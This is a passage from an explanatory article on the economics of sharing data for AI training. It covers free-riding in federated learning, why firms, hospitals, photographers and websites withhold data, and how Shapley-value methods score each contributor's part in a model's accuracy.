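Karimireddy and colleagues first assume that each participant knows the others' costs. Without this knowledge, a carmaker cannot tell whether its costs are the lowest, and it may wait to see whether someone else collects data first. Two carmakers could also collect at the same time and duplicate each other's work. Hidden costs are a bigger problem for schemes that try to stop free-riding by asking each participant to contribute as much data as it would collect alone. Bornstein, Bedi and colleagues point out in *FACT or Fiction* that a participant can exaggerate its costs so that the operator expects less data from it.

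The essential conditions for free-riding are that accuracy depends only on the total amount of data and that each additional data point helps less than the one before. The exact accuracy formula matters less. In Bornstein and colleagues' formula, error falls in proportion to 1/m, faster than in Karimireddy and colleagues' formula, but each participant still collects one fewer data point for every data point that others provide.

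The second condition fails if a model becomes valuable only when it passes a test. Suppose a regulator approves driving models at 94 per cent accuracy, which takes 40,000 recordings, and approval is worth $300,000 to each carmaker. The recordings cost $400,000, so no carmaker would make them all alone. But if each of the ten carmakers has agreed to make 4,000, one that backs out saves $40,000 and loses the $300,000, because the pool falls short. Free-riding is therefore unattractive when every contribution is essential. However, as with the hospitals' hundred-recording rule, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute.

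Rivalry can make free-riding worse. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), an organisation generates only the minimum amount of data when it loses more to stronger competitors than it gains from the shared model.

### Repeated dealings

If a carmaker free-rides this year, the others may refuse to collect data for it next year. Suppose the ten agree to collect the planner's 46,400 recordings every year, at a cost of about $46,000 per carmaker. A carmaker that skips its share saves the $46,000 but loses about $5,000 because the shared model is slightly worse. If the others respond by returning to the equilibrium with a single contributor, it loses about $61,000 in every later year. It is better off contributing unless it values next year's money at less than about 40 per cent of this year's.

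The threat fails if everyone knows which year will be the last. Nobody can punish free-riding in the final year, so nobody contributes that year, which removes the reason to contribute the year before, and so on back to the start. The punishment also hurts the carmakers that carry it out, so they may be tempted to forgive. They also have to detect free-riding before they can punish it. Zhang and colleagues assume that participants know how much data each of the others used and that the server can check it, which would be difficult if encryption hid the individual updates.

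With those assumptions, Zhang and colleagues designed a punishment strategy that reduced the number of free riders by up to 99.3 per cent and increased the data used by up to 82.3 per cent in simulations where organisations calculate their interests perfectly. Real firms do sometimes cooperate over the long term. Zhang and colleagues mention MELLODDY, a drug research project whose 17 partners repeatedly trained models together. *Designing Incentive Mechanisms for Sustainable and High-Quality Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that stable cooperation depends on the difficulty of the task, the quality of the participants' data, how much they mind the costs, and how heavily they discount the future.

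Some groups have no central server to record what each participant contributes. Wang (2025), in *Incentivizing Data Contributions in Decentralized Collaborative Learning*, designed a data-sharing protocol for this setting and analysed strategies that participants could use to encourage cooperation when they interact repeatedly. *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) assumes that participants are less calculating and adjust their behaviour to the payoffs they observe. It uses reputation to discourage participants from skipping training while accepting others' updates.

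### Empty model updates

In federated learning, a participant can pretend to contribute by sending back the current model's parameters without doing any training, perhaps with small random changes so that they look new. Computer scientists call this a free-rider attack. Zhang and colleagues list several ways to detect it, including software that learns what normal updates look like and flags unusual ones.

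Under free sharing, a carmaker that collects nothing breaks no rule and, unlike an attacker, doesn't deceive the operator. Catching every attacker would therefore not add any recordings to the ten carmakers' pool. But if the operator gave the model only to contributors, a carmaker that didn't want to pay for recordings would have a reason to send empty updates. Neither kind of free-riding is sabotage, which means sending harmful updates to damage the model. Bornstein and colleagues exclude sabotage from their analysis and assume that participants are selfish but want the model to work.

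### Whether people free-ride in practice

The theorem assumes that participants care only about their own accuracy and costs. People often contribute more than this assumption implies, although Karimireddy and colleagues warn that even generous contributors give less once they suspect others of free-riding. The closest laboratory evidence comes from experiments in which people pay to discover something that others can also use.

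In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had people choose repeatedly between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that might be better or worse. People could learn about the risky option only when someone tried it. In some groups its quality was the same for every member, so each could learn by watching the others. In the other groups it varied independently from person to person. People who could learn from their partners tried the risky option less often and earned more. They also spent more time with exactly one member exploring while the others watched.

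*Be My Guinea Pig* reports a simpler experiment with two players, one of whom had less to lose by trying the risky option. In at least 96 per cent of the cases where only one player tried it in the first round, that player was the one with less to lose. This is close to the theorem's prediction that the participant with the lowest costs does the work.

*How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) found much more cooperation than theory predicts. In the experiment, 384 students worked in pairs on projects that might or might not be any good, and a breakthrough by either partner paid both. When partners could not see each other's effort, they put in 61 per cent of the maximum in the first stage of a joint project, against the 34 per cent predicted for selfish players. When they could see it, they put in 71 per cent, against a prediction of only 10 per cent. The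 prediction is lower in this case because a visible failure after a great effort discourages the other partner. The students changed partners after every round, so they had little reason to expect a partner to return their effort later. Brütt thinks that visible effort let people lead by example and set a norm of working hard. A pool operator could try the same by publishing what each participant contributes, though companies may respond less to example than students did.

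Goodwill may also depend on who benefits. Hillebrand and Hornuf (2021) found that people are less willing to donate their data to private industry than to universities or government. However, Rockenbach et al., in *Paying with your personal data*, studied a game in which a large player profits from the information others provide, and found that the unequal benefits did not affect people's willingness to provide it.

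For companies, the best comparison is oil exploration in the North Sea. An oil company that drills an exploration well learns something about the surrounding area, and so do its rivals if they see the result. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, used drilling records from 1964 to 1990 to estimate how companies weighed drilling immediately against waiting for a neighbour's results. Companies saw a rival's results about 64 per cent of the time. In simulations with the estimated model, removing the incentive to free-ride brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's surplus by 52 per cent. The companies therefore seem to have behaved much as the theory predicts, although they delayed drilling more than they abandoned it.

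British rules kept data from wells confidential for about five years. Hodgson simulated other periods and found that having no confidentiality was best, raising the surplus by 28 per cent. Immediate disclosure encouraged companies to wait, but it also stopped them from drilling where a rival had already found nothing, and the second effect was larger. Seven and a half years of confidentiality was also better than the existing rule, because companies that could learn less from their neighbours had more reason to drill. As with the ten carmakers, free sharing can leave an industry better off even when it reduces the incentive to collect data.

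## Why owners withhold data they already have

Hospital A has already paid for its scans, and withholding them won't recover the money. A free-rider wants to avoid paying to produce data, whereas an owner who withholds data has already paid and expects to lose something by releasing it. The hospital will release its scans only in return for more than it expects to lose to a competitor or in a lawsuit, which could be much more or much less than the scans cost.

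### Fear of helping a rival

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, work out when two competitors would agree to pool their data. Their example is a city's taxi market, where each firm trains a model on past trips to schedule its drivers. With two firms, each firm's cost of driving one kilometre is

c(n) = a + b/n^β

Here n is the number of trips in the firm's training data, a is the cost with a perfect model, b sets the extra cost of poor scheduling, and β determines how quickly data reduces that extra cost. If the firms pool their data, both end up with the same model and the same costs. The firm with less data saves more and can use the saving to win customers, so it always gains from pooling. The firm with more data gains only if

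(2 − γ)(n₁^−β − (n₁ + n₂)^−β) > γ(n₂^−β − n₁^−β)

where n₁ is its own number of trips, n₂ is its rival's, and γ measures how similar the two services are, from 0 (unrelated) to nearly 1 (almost interchangeable). The left side reflects the larger firm's own saving and the right side the cost advantage it gives up. The table shows how much data the rival must have, as a share of the larger firm's, before the larger firm will pool. It uses a β of one half, as in the square-root rule.

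| Similarity of services (γ) | Firms choose how much service to offer | Firms choose their prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 85% |

In the middle row, a firm with 10,000 trips would pool with a rival that had 5,000 but refuse one that had 4,000. The requirement is strictest when the services are alike and the firms compete on price, since even a small cost advantage is then valuable. Harder learning tasks make sharing modestly more attractive. With γ at 0.5 and firms choosing how much service to offer, lowering β from 1 to one quarter reduces the requirement from 50 to 41 per cent. Hospital A would therefore probably turn C away, because C has hardly any recordings to offer.

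The firms could also share only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the firms would agree on the deal that maximises the product of their gains. The smaller firm then shares all its data and the larger firm shares a fraction. If the firms have 10,000 and 3,000 trips and γ and β are both one half, the larger firm shares about 1,100 trips in return for all 3,000 of its rival's. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would have refused to share. But allowing partial sharing can also reduce the amount shared. If the rival had 5,000 trips, the larger firm would share all 10,000 of its own under the all-or-nothing rule, but only about 4,500 if it could bargain.

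*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) proposes a data-sharing contract for firms that compete on the quality of their models. Hotel-booking sites, for example, recommend hotels whose prices they don't control, and a more accurate site attracts more visitors and sells to more of them. The contract leaves rivals' relative market shares unchanged. It gives each firm just enough extra data to raise every firm's accuracy by the same proportion, up to the point where the firm that started with the most data has all of the data.

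Suppose three booking sites make up the whole market, each site's share of visitors is proportional to its accuracy, and the chance that a visitor books equals the site's accuracy. The results below use the accuracy formula from statistical learning theory, with a_opt at 95 per cent and k at 10,000.

| | Large site | Medium site | Small site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past bookings it owns | 400,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
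| Accuracy alone | 63.4% | 50.3% | 31.8% |
| Change in sales if everyone shares everything | −14% | +36% | +242% |
| Bookings it can use under the contract | 700,000 | 268,000 | 113,000 |
| Change in sales under the contract | +12% | +12% | +12% |

Full sharing produces the most total sales, but the large site would lose by it and refuse. All three sites gain under the contract, though the small site must hand over 100,000 bookings and gets only 13,000 in return. Customers are worse off than under full sharing, which would give all three sites 71 per cent accuracy. Competition authorities might also examine an agreement designed to keep market shares fixed.

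Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on data from a real hotel recommendation system and found that sharing helped most when the task was hard or the firms started with similar amounts of data. This agrees with the taxi model. Neither team studied real firms' decisions. Both also assume that all the firms' records come from the same population, so their models would underestimate how much Hospital B's recordings of newborns are worth to A.

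### Hoarding and the ownership of data

A firm may also fear that a competitor will replace it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, customers generate data whenever they use a firm's product, which the firm can sell to other firms. The more data it sells, the more likely a newcomer is to take over its market, so it stops selling when the income from a little more data would no longer cover the added risk. But Jones and Tonetti explain that the knowledge of how to make the product survives when a firm fails, so its shareholders lose much more than society does. Firms therefore hoard data that would do more good if others could use it too.

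Jones and Tonetti compare this with an economy in which customers own the data. A Tesla driver could sell the same driving records to both Tesla and its competitor Waymo, and would have no reason to protect Tesla's lead. Tesla would charge more for its cars because it could no longer keep the data to itself, but drivers would earn money from their records. Drivers would also withhold some data to protect their privacy, which a firm that owns the data ignores when deciding how much to use.

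Jones and Tonetti compared people's welfare under customer and firm ownership of data for many combinations of privacy costs and displacement risks. Customer ownership usually came out ahead, often by a wide margin, and firm ownership's advantage never exceeded the equivalent of 0.7 per cent of consumption. In their main example, selling all of a firm's data adds 20 percentage points to its yearly risk of displacement. Income per person grew by 0.67 per cent a year when data sales were banned and 0.79 per cent when firms used data broadly, a difference that would make people about 6 per cent richer after fifty years. They offer these figures as illustrations, not as measurements of the real economy.

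The case for customer ownership depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that customers cannot commit to selling their data to only one company. If drivers could make that commitment to Tesla, Tesla could pay them for it and continue to withhold the data from other companies. In practice, a carmaker might write exclusivity into the sales contract, and many buyers would probably accept it for a small discount.

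The model also assumes that data is a free by-product of consumption, which fits driving records better than medical ones. If patients owned their ECGs, they would have no commercial reason to refuse to share them with Hospital C. But Hospital A would have less reason to pay for extra scans if C could get them from the patients.

### Showing data to a buyer

A manufacturer that wants to buy Hospital A's recordings will ask to see them first. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers don't know what information is worth until they have it, and that once they have it they no longer need to pay. This problem, known as Arrow's paradox, gives owners a reason to withhold data even from a buyer who would pay a good price.

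The paradox is less severe for a dataset than for an idea. Someone who hears an invention explained may be able to use it at once, whereas a hospital can show a buyer twenty recordings and keep the other four hundred. But a sample gives only a rough idea of what the full set is worth, because its value depends on what data the buyer already has. Tsoy and Konstantinov avoid the problem by assuming that each firm knows how many records its rival has and what kind they are. A real buyer would have to trust the seller for this information.

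A trusted third party could train a model on the manufacturer's data combined with another owner's, and tell the manufacturer only how much the added data improved accuracy. The other owner would then have to let the third party see its records, and the manufacturer might still learn a good deal about them by requesting many such tests.

### Privacy and the law

Hospital B's lawyers worry most about a leak. The hospital cannot recall a medical record once it is public. The staff who approved the release would take the blame, while most of the benefit of sharing would go to patients elsewhere. The law also makes the lawyers cautious. European data protection law treats health records as a special category that organisations may process only on specific grounds. American hospitals generally must get the patient's authorisation or remove identifying details before they share records for purposes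 such as product development.

People's attitudes to privacy are less predictable. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey in which most of the MIT students questioned would give away three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza. They also cite evidence that genetic testing spreads faster where people control who sees their results. Control over later uses may persuade some people more than money would. A person's records can also reveal things about relatives who never agreed to share anything, which complicates any attempt to price the records.

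It is often hard to tell how much of a refusal is about privacy. A hospital that fears competition has good reason to cite confidentiality instead, because that objection sounds more respectable and may also be true.

### Photographers and artists

Photographers also worry that a model trained on their work will itself compete with them. Several researchers have studied how contributors respond when a platform offers their work for AI training or launches its own AI tool.

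The clearest evidence comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free use. In August 2020, it released 25,000 nature photographs that companies could use to train commercial AI. It didn't pay the photographers or let them opt out, though they could delete their pictures or close their accounts. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares the 8,298 contributors with work in the dataset to 3,754 others whose pictures met the same criteria but were left out because the dataset was limited to 25,000. Unsplash's database had listed the eligible pictures in an order almost unrelated to their age or popularity, so inclusion was close to random.

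Affected contributors had been uploading about 2.9 photographs a month. After the release, they uploaded about 1.1 fewer a month than expected from the comparison group's trend, a fall of nearly 40 per cent. They were also slightly more likely to leave. By May 2023, about 4.5 per cent of their accounts had no photographs left on the site, against 3.8 per cent in the comparison group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

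Photographers with more at stake reacted more strongly. Those who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by about 1.6 a month, while the others cut theirs by 0.7. Contributors with several pictures in the dataset cut their uploads by 45 per cent, and those with only one by 22 per cent. The overall fall in uploads grew from 34 to 49 per cent after August 2022, when the release of Stable Diffusion let people generate images on a home computer. This pattern fits a fear of replacement, although professionals may have resented the unpaid use of their work more than amateurs did. Affected contributors were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a later programme that pays photographers and forbids AI training on their pictures.

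Peukert and colleagues also looked at 1,084 contributors who had Instagram accounts. Those with pictures in the dataset posted less on Unsplash but just as much on Instagram. They seem to have kept taking photographs but withheld them from the platform that had offered their work for training. Contributors whose pictures appeared only in a larger Unsplash dataset, restricted to non-commercial research, showed no such change. This suggests that contributors minded commercial use more than research, or that those in the larger dataset hardly noticed its release.

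The new uploads also became less useful as training data. Uploads of pictures that Unsplash's editors chose to feature fell by about 60 per cent. Judged by their keywords, new pictures from the affected group were on average about 5 per cent more similar to the existing collection and had about 29 per cent more near-duplicates in it. Most of this loss of novelty came from a change in who was still uploading, as individual photographers had changed their subjects very little.

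The study's main weakness is that the lottery was between pictures, not people, so active photographers were more likely to have a picture in the dataset. If very active photographers tend to slow down anyway, some of the fall would have happened without the release. But Peukert and colleagues found similar results when they gave less weight to contributors with many pictures, and the two groups' uploads had moved together for the previous 18 months. They also estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39 per cent. This is less certain, because it assumes that everyone would react like the affected group. Photographers might react less if all their competitors were in the same position, or more if they organised a protest.

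*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* studies a platform that released a dataset. The art site DeviantArt instead launched an image generator, DreamUp, in November 2022. It also made its members' art available for AI training by default, but reversed this after two days of protest. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists on the site with 559 craft artists, whose work, such as jewellery and dolls, is harder for an image generator to replace. No one in either group used AI in their work. The digital artists published 21 per cent fewer works than the craft artists' trend would predict. A different statistical method gave an estimate of 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The data exclude artists who had closed their accounts before Lin collected them, which probably makes the estimated fall too small.

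As on Unsplash, artists who also used Instagram posted about as much there as before. This makes it less likely that they were giving up art because of the several image generators released in the preceding months. They had not lost their audience either, since views and downloads per work did not fall significantly. Lin attributes the drop in posting to copyright concerns, but the launch both introduced a new competitor and put the artists' work to a new use, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

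Lin found no decline in quality. Works that artists published on both sites still received more likes on Instagram than works they kept off DeviantArt, by about the same margin as before, and the better artists cut back no more than the others. The Unsplash results suggest a decline. The difference may be partly because Unsplash's editors select pictures for reuse as well as beauty, and because many artists find paying clients on DeviantArt, which gives them a reason to keep showing their best work there.

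Creators may also object to a platform's attitude to AI even when the platform says it has not used their work. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*, by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose, examines two Chinese art platforms that made opposite decisions about AI within two weeks of each other in early 2023. Lofter launched an image generator, which it said was not trained on members' work, and withdrew it within days. Graffiti Kingdom banned AI-generated art. According to the Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026), uploads to Lofter fell by more than 15 per cent and stayed lower for at least six months. Uploads to Graffiti Kingdom rose for about two months, then returned to their earlier level.

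General news about AI is unlikely to explain the change in uploads, because the platforms' uploads moved in opposite directions at nearly the same time. But the study cannot show how many artists believed Lofter's assurance about their work. Only 7 per cent of the complaints the researchers analysed were about how the tool worked. The rest expressed broader worries about replacement, poor quality and copyright. Popular artists and those with accounts elsewhere cut back most on Lofter, presumably because they had other places to show their work. Lin reports that an earlier version of the study put the fall at 40 to 50 per cent, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. A platform may not win contributors back by cancelling the project they objected to.

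### What people do when told about training

People may also change what they contribute. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) ran two experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants decided whether to accept offers, and some learned that their decisions would train an AI for future participants.

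In the first experiment, some participants could choose whether to let the AI train on their decisions. Most agreed, and most of them didn't read the explanation of how their data would be used. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like participants who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, perhaps because they wanted to teach the AI to be fair. In the second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

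The readers had chosen to read, so they may already have been less tolerant of unfair offers. The participants also risked little by agreeing, so their willingness is weak evidence of what a photographer or a hospital would do. The experiments matter most for developers who count how many people consent. A dataset can change even when nearly all its contributors stay, because some of them now act to benefit the model.

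### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners usually post notices against scraping in robots.txt, a file that can give different instructions to each named scraper, or crawler. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies of 14,000 websites to track their restrictions from 2016 to April 2024. These sites had supplied text to three widely used training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma.

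In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text in these collections came from sites that completely blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest and best-maintained sites it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent in a year, and among the news sites in that group it reached nearly 45 per cent. Longpre and colleagues expected another 2 to 4 per cent of all the text to be off limits by April 2025. Restrictions in websites' terms of service covered 45 to 55 per cent of the text.

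The rise in blocking began soon after OpenAI and Google announced separate names for their AI crawlers, which allowed a newspaper to refuse AI training without disappearing from search results. In the most important part of C4, sites that supplied 9.8 per cent of the text blocked Google's AI crawler, but sites that supplied only 1.0 per cent blocked its search crawler. Sites blocked OpenAI's crawler for 25.9 per cent of the text and Meta's for 4.1 per cent. Many publishers had probably not heard of Meta's crawler, which seems a likelier reason for the gap than greater trust in Meta. A site that wants to refuse all AI crawlers has to keep adding names to its list.

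These figures show how many owners refused, which may differ greatly from how much data developers lost. Robots.txt has no legal force of its own. Longpre and colleagues report that all the major search engines respect it, but that most crawlers ignore the terms of service. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove copies a developer already has. If developers do comply, their new data will contain less news and discussion and relatively more text from shops and organisations' websites. The person who edits robots.txt is also rarely the person who wrote the pages, so a forum's decision to block or allow crawlers may not reflect what its members want.

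### Questions that people no longer post

Activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after the release of ChatGPT. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot no longer needs to post the question, whatever they think of AI training, and other programmers then have nothing to answer. This is different from withholding data, because the public exchange that would have become training data never takes place.

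The research that Peukert and colleagues review leaves the effect on quality unclear. Burtch and colleagues (2024) found fewer users and questions, and fewer and worse answers. Quinn and Gutt (2025) found that people contributed less but the quality of their contributions improved, which would make sense if chatbots took over the easy questions. We can't tell from a fall in total activity alone whether people contribute less because they object or because they have found a quicker way to get answers, and the same site probably has both groups.

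Payment might bring back an expert who stopped answering questions on Stack Overflow in protest, but it is unlikely to make people wait for a stranger's reply when a chatbot can help them at once. Some of the missing information still exists in private. When a programmer tells a chatbot that its suggestion failed and pastes in the error message, the company that runs the chatbot gets a record that Stack Overflow's readers and rival chatbot developers never see.

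### Training without handing over the data

Some technical methods, such as federated learning, let owners contribute to a model without handing over their records. This makes it harder for a buyer or partner to copy the dataset. Federated learning also partly addresses the privacy problem, though model updates can sometimes reveal details of the records behind them.

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit research organisation, introduced FlexOlmo, a language model design that gives data owners more control after training. Each owner takes a copy of the same public model and trains an additional part, called an expert, on its own private data. The owner then shares the expert but not the data. Ai2 combines the experts into one model, which directs each piece of text to the experts that suit it best. Owners can train at different times, without the repeated rounds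 of federated learning. An operator can later remove one owner's expert without retraining the rest.

This could ease Arrow's paradox, because a buyer can test the model with and without an expert without seeing the text it was trained on. It also gives the owner some bargaining power, as long as the operator keeps the model on its own computers. If the operator has released the model for download, the owner cannot withdraw the expert from existing copies. The method suits a publisher or hospital with a large archive better than a single photographer, who has neither the computing power to train an expert nor enough pictures to make one useful.

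Neither method reduces the risk of helping a competitor. If federated training gives Hospital C a better model, Hospital A may lose the same patients it would have lost by sending C the recordings. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that firms may therefore refuse federated learning even when they have no privacy concerns. A photographer who fears being replaced is in the same position, because the model can compete for her clients even if her pictures never leave her computer.

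## How a contributor's part in a model's accuracy is measured

Hospital A may agree to share its recordings if the reward reflects how much those recordings improve the model. The pool operator then needs a data valuation method, which scores each contributor's part in the model's performance. Different methods can give very different scores for the same data, especially when contributors' data overlaps.

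### Volume, leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Suppose Hospitals A and B treat similar children, so their recordings are nearly interchangeable, while Hospital C's patients are different. The operator trains a separate model on each combination of the hospitals' data and rates each model from 0 (useless) to 100 (perfect).

| Data used | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
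| Worth of the model | 60 | 60 | 40 | 62 | 85 | 85 | 86 |

The simplest measure is volume, the number of records each contributor supplies. If A and B have 300 recordings each and C has 150, A and B each get 40 per cent of the credit and C gets 20 per cent. Volume is easy to calculate, but it doesn't account for the fact that B's recordings add almost nothing to A's.

The leave-one-out value is the performance lost when one contributor's data is removed from the full set. For A it is 86 − 85 = 1, for B it is also 1, and for C it is 86 − 62 = 24. These values add up to 26, although the model is worth 86. A and B score low because each can replace the other. If both left, the model's worth would fall to 40, so leave-one-out is a poor guide to the loss from removing two hospitals, even though it correctly measures the loss from removing one.

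The Shapley value also counts what a contributor would add to smaller pools. For contributor i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, v(S) is the worth of a model trained on the data of group S, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution, the improvement when i joins that group. If contributors arrive in random order, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula therefore gives i's average marginal contribution over all possible orders, which is easier to calculate by hand.

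| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 2 | 24 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 1 | 25 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 60 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 60 | 25 |
| C, A, B | 45 | 1 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Average | 28.2 | 28.2 | 29.7 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to exactly 86. A earns 165 of its 169 points in the three orders in which it joins before B, and B likewise earns most of its points when it joins before A. In effect, they share the credit for the information they have in common, so neither gets almost none.

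The Shapley value does not show whether the hospitals' data overlaps. If the data did not overlap and the three hospitals added 28.2, 28.2 and 29.7 points to accuracy, their Shapley values would be the same, but removing B would lower accuracy by 28 points instead of one. An operator who wants to know whether it can do without B also needs the leave-one-out value.

### The conditions behind the formula

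Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published the formula in 1953 to divide the gains from any joint project. He proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the value of the whole group (efficiency). Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group must get the same score (symmetry). A contributor who never adds anything must get zero. If the operator adds the results of two tests, each contributor's score on the combined test must be the sum of its scores on the two tests (additivity).

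The first three conditions are easy to defend as fair, though people may disagree about symmetry. It gives A and B equal scores even if A collected its recordings years earlier and B's added little by the time they arrived. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proposes a variant that relaxes symmetry.

Additivity has a weaker claim to fairness, because its benefits are practical and don't settle what each contributor deserves. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, defend it mainly as a convenience that lets an operator calculate scores separately for each use of the data and then add them up. It also means that a contributor's score on a test of a thousand children is the same whether the operator marks the test as a whole or child by child.

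But the result depends heavily on additivity. If the operator divides the 86 points in proportion to the leave-one-out values, A and B get 3.3 points each and C gets 79.4. Jia and colleagues prove that rules of this kind meet the other three conditions and fail only additivity. Someone who thinks C deserves most of the credit because it is the only irreplaceable hospital could reasonably reject additivity and prefer this division.

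### The first experiments on training data

Jia and colleagues were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the United States. Patients would submit parts of their medical records, analysts would pay to train models on them, and the market would have to divide the payments among the patients. In *What is your data worth?*, published the same year, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) named the method Data Shapley. They derived the formula from three conditions, leaving out efficiency, and mistakenly claimed that no other formula satisfies them. Other formulas do, and later researchers have used those formulas.

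Ghorbani and Zou first tested whether low scores identify bad data. They gave wrong labels to some examples in three datasets, of emails, flowers and clothing, then inspected the examples from the lowest score upwards. They found the wrong labels after fewer inspections with Data Shapley scores than with leave-one-out scores. For two of the three models, using leave-one-out scores worked about as well as inspecting examples at random.

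They also used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict which of 1,000 people would develop breast or skin cancer. Removing the people with the highest scores quickly made the models worse, and removing those with the lowest made them better. They then trained a second model to estimate a person's score from their records, and used it to choose new participants from a pool of 2,000. Adding the people with the highest estimates improved predictions more than adding people at random.

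When 22 health centres were scored instead of individuals, Nottingham got a clearly negative score for predicting colon cancer, though its records may have been accurate. Across the whole dataset, people who developed the disease tended to be older, but Nottingham showed no significant age difference, so its records weakened a pattern that was useful elsewhere. A negative score therefore doesn't prove careless work, and an operator who pays by score would need to decide how to treat such a centre.

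Jia and colleagues found that the more random noise they added to pictures of handwritten digits, the less valuable the pictures became. Adding noise is a common way to protect privacy, so contributors who do this would probably earn less.

### Calculating the scores with fewer models

The exact Shapley value requires the worth of every possible group, and finding each one means training a model. Three hospitals form eight groups, including the empty one. The 22 health centres form about 4.2 million, and for 1,000 individual patients the number of groups has 302 digits.

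The usual solution is to sample random orders of the contributors. For each order, the operator adds the contributors one at a time, trains a model after each addition and records the improvement, then averages the results across orders. Each order of 22 centres requires 22 models, so the 64 orders used in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) would require at most 1,408. That paper also reduces the computation by reusing results for groups that come up more than once and by training a less compute-intensive substitute for the real model.

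Ghorbani and Zou's version of sampling stops partway through each order, once the model is almost as good as one trained on all the data, and counts the remaining contributors as adding nothing. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough for an exact calculation, the correlation between the estimated and exact scores was between 0.984 and 0.995. On larger datasets, Ghorbani and Zou could only compare shorter calculations with longer ones. The ranking from calculating only the first quarter of each order had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from the full version.

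Jia and colleagues proposed a method that tests random groups of contributors and uses each result to estimate everyone's score. For N contributors, the number of tests grows roughly as N(log N)², compared with N² log N for ordinary sampling. Wang and Jia (2023) improved the method in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, but they report that neither their own tests nor those of several other teams showed a clear advantage in practice. Ordinary sampling measures each person's marginal contribution directly, which makes the estimates less noisy when there are few contributors.

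Another shortcut is to give everyone the same score. Jia and colleagues proved that this becomes a good approximation in large datasets if removing any one example hardly changes the model. However, their proof allows two scores to differ by an amount that shrinks roughly as (log N)/N, where N is the number of examples, while the average score shrinks faster, as 1/N. One contributor could therefore still deserve several times as much as another, so the proof only weakly supports paying everyone equally.

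### Estimates from a single training run

For a large language model, even one extra training run may be too expensive. Researchers therefore estimate the scores from gradients, which the training software calculates anyway. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each measuring how a small change in that parameter would change the loss on the example. If a training example and a test case have similar gradients, a training step that reduces the loss on one will probably reduce it on the other.

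Influence functions, the best-known method of this kind, use the gradients of a finished model to estimate how it would change if one example had been missing. They are an approximation of leave-one-out and share its weakness with overlapping data. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead calculate a Shapley value for every training step and add up the results. In the simpler version, the score of example z is

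score(z) = Σ ηₜ × gₜ(z) · gₜ(test)

The sum covers the training steps that used z, and ηₜ is the size of step t. The dot product of the two gradients is large when they point in the same direction. The score estimates how much training on z reduced the test loss.

The method was tested on GPT-2 small, a language model with about 124 million parameters that takes around four days to train on one specialised processor. The simpler version added almost nothing to the training time, and its error in estimating the change in loss at each step was generally below 10 per cent. But it treats the examples in a step as independent, so if recordings from A and B appeared in the same step, both would get full credit for the same information. A more elaborate version accounts for this overlap. Its error was below 4 per cent, but training took about twice as long.

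About 16 per cent of the training texts got negative scores. When Wang, Mittal and colleagues removed these texts and trained the model again, it reached the same loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps. In another test, they had a chatbot write new stories on topics similar to those in a Wikipedia article about a musician, including one about a violinist who discovers jazz. Out of some 320,000 training texts, the article ranked about 142nd on average for its contribution to predicting such stories. A search for matching words ranked it about 20,900th. The researchers argue that owners should be paid even when a model's output does not resemble their work. The ranking supports the claim that the article had an influence, but it is weak evidence of how large that influence was, because a text can rank highly among 320,000 others and still have a tiny effect.

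The reported errors also apply only to single training steps. They do not show how closely the scores match the effect of leaving a contributor out from the start, which the original Shapley value measures. The method requires the operator to choose the test before training begins. It also assumes a simple form of training, so the scores are a rougher approximation for Adam, the more complicated form that most developers use.

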